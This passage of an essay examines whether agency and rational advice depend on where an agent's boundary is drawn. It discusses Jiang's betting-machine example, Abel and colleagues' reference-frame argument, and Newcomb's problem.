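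In Jiang's simplest example, a program has only one action, which has a payoff of 1 in situation A and 0 in situation B. The situations are equally common, and the program always predicts a payoff of 0.5. This prediction is exactly right if the boundary hides the difference between A and B, but wrong in both situations if the boundary reveals it. Revealing the difference also lowers a standard guarantee for the program's average payoff from 0.5 to −0.5, even though a program with only one action can't lose anything through a bad choice.

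Jiang lists the optimal policy among the quantities that depend on the boundary. Suppose a machine can bet on whether a pseudo-random number generator will next produce a 0 or a 1. It receives 1 if it bets correctly, nothing if it bets incorrectly, and 0.6 if it declines to bet. If the boundary makes the generator's internal state one of the machine's inputs, the optimal policy is to calculate the next number and bet on it, which is worth 1. If the only input is what appears on the machine's screen, betting is worth 0.5, so the optimal policy is to decline.

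A machine that sees only the screen would learn nothing useful by copying an expert that knows the generator's state. The expert would bet on each number about half the time and never decline, so its imitator would average 0.5 instead of 0.6. Jiang proves more generally that an optimal expert's demonstrations can be completely useless to a learner with less information.

The expected return of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary. Always declining has an expected return of 0.6 under both descriptions, as anyone can check by running the machine. The optimal policy changes because the boundary determines which policies are compared. Jiang therefore proposes guarantees that compare a learner only with policies that its own functions can express. Among the policies the machine can carry out, the best one doesn't depend on where someone draws the boundary.

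### The argument that agency is relative

Abel and colleagues extend the claim from boundaries to agency itself. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal.
2. Almost any agent has several plausible boundaries.
3. Whether a system is the source of its actions can depend on which variables appear in the causal model.
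4. Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so one needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
5. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A rule that assigns an action to each input changes its action when the input changes, but the rule itself stays the same.
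6. Any measurement of agency therefore requires a choice on each of these points. Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a reference frame.

They call the argument philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work. For the second step, they cite a numbered proposition of Jiang's, but it is about whether data can verify a common assumption in learning theory. Jiang's separate list of quantities that depend on the boundary supports their claim better. For the third step, they quote Kenton and colleagues, who grant that the discovery of an agent depends on the choice of variables.

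The steps support the conclusion that someone has to make these choices before measuring agency, but they don't show that different choices always lead to different answers. Abel and colleagues claim only that their points hold for "nearly all" agents or "many" systems, or that certain cases exist, so a system could still count as an agent under every reasonable frame. The argument gives less support to their claim that the choices are arbitrary. In the parasite example, the verdict depends on whether the list of variables includes the nerve signal, but the list without it misdescribes what the agent knows.

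*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* likewise treats boundaries as part of a model of the world rather than of the world itself. It adds that an agent may draw its own boundary, and that doing so can change its set of actions. For example, an agent might rewrite itself if it starts to regard becoming a different type of agent as an action.

### Whether rational advice is relative too

If agency depends on a frame, it follows that advice does too only if every frame is equally suitable for giving advice. The best option does depend on the list of options, but a frame is unsuitable if using it leads to advice the agent can't follow, such as advice that the betting machine use the generator's internal state.

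Bohr's person with a stick is a milder case. If a frame treats the stick as part of her, her options are everything she can do while holding it. If the frame excludes the stick, her options also include dropping it or handing it to someone else. In Garrabrant and colleagues' terms, the second agent can become the first by committing to hold on. If she is free to let go, she should choose from the longer list of options. The two frames lead to different advice, but the advice doesn't conflict, because the shorter list is only for deciding what to do if she keeps the stick.

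Abel and colleagues suggest that one could select frames by their predictive or explanatory power, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In the parasite example, this favours the nerve signal. A frame that treats a still hand as one of the agent's options predicts that the hand will stay still whenever the agent chooses that. But among agents who have the urge and try to keep their hands still, a tenth have hands that move anyway. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* similarly recommends the simplest description that fits an agent's behaviour, but notes that descriptions can be equally simple. For example, saying that a thermostat cares about its temperature reading is as simple as saying that it cares about the internal state the reading produces.

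Predicting what an agent will do is also different from advising it. A frame that gives the agent a single option and leaves everything else to the environment can fit any behaviour perfectly, but it is no use for advice because the agent has nothing to choose between. A frame used for advice has to predict how outcomes vary with the agent's choices.

This requirement doesn't decide between the two frames for Newcomb's problem. The frame of dispositions correctly predicts what agents find when they deliberate, and the frame of acts correctly predicts what they find when a coin toss replaces their decisions. Choosing between the frames therefore depends on the earlier dispute over whether the results of the coin experiment apply to deliberate choices.
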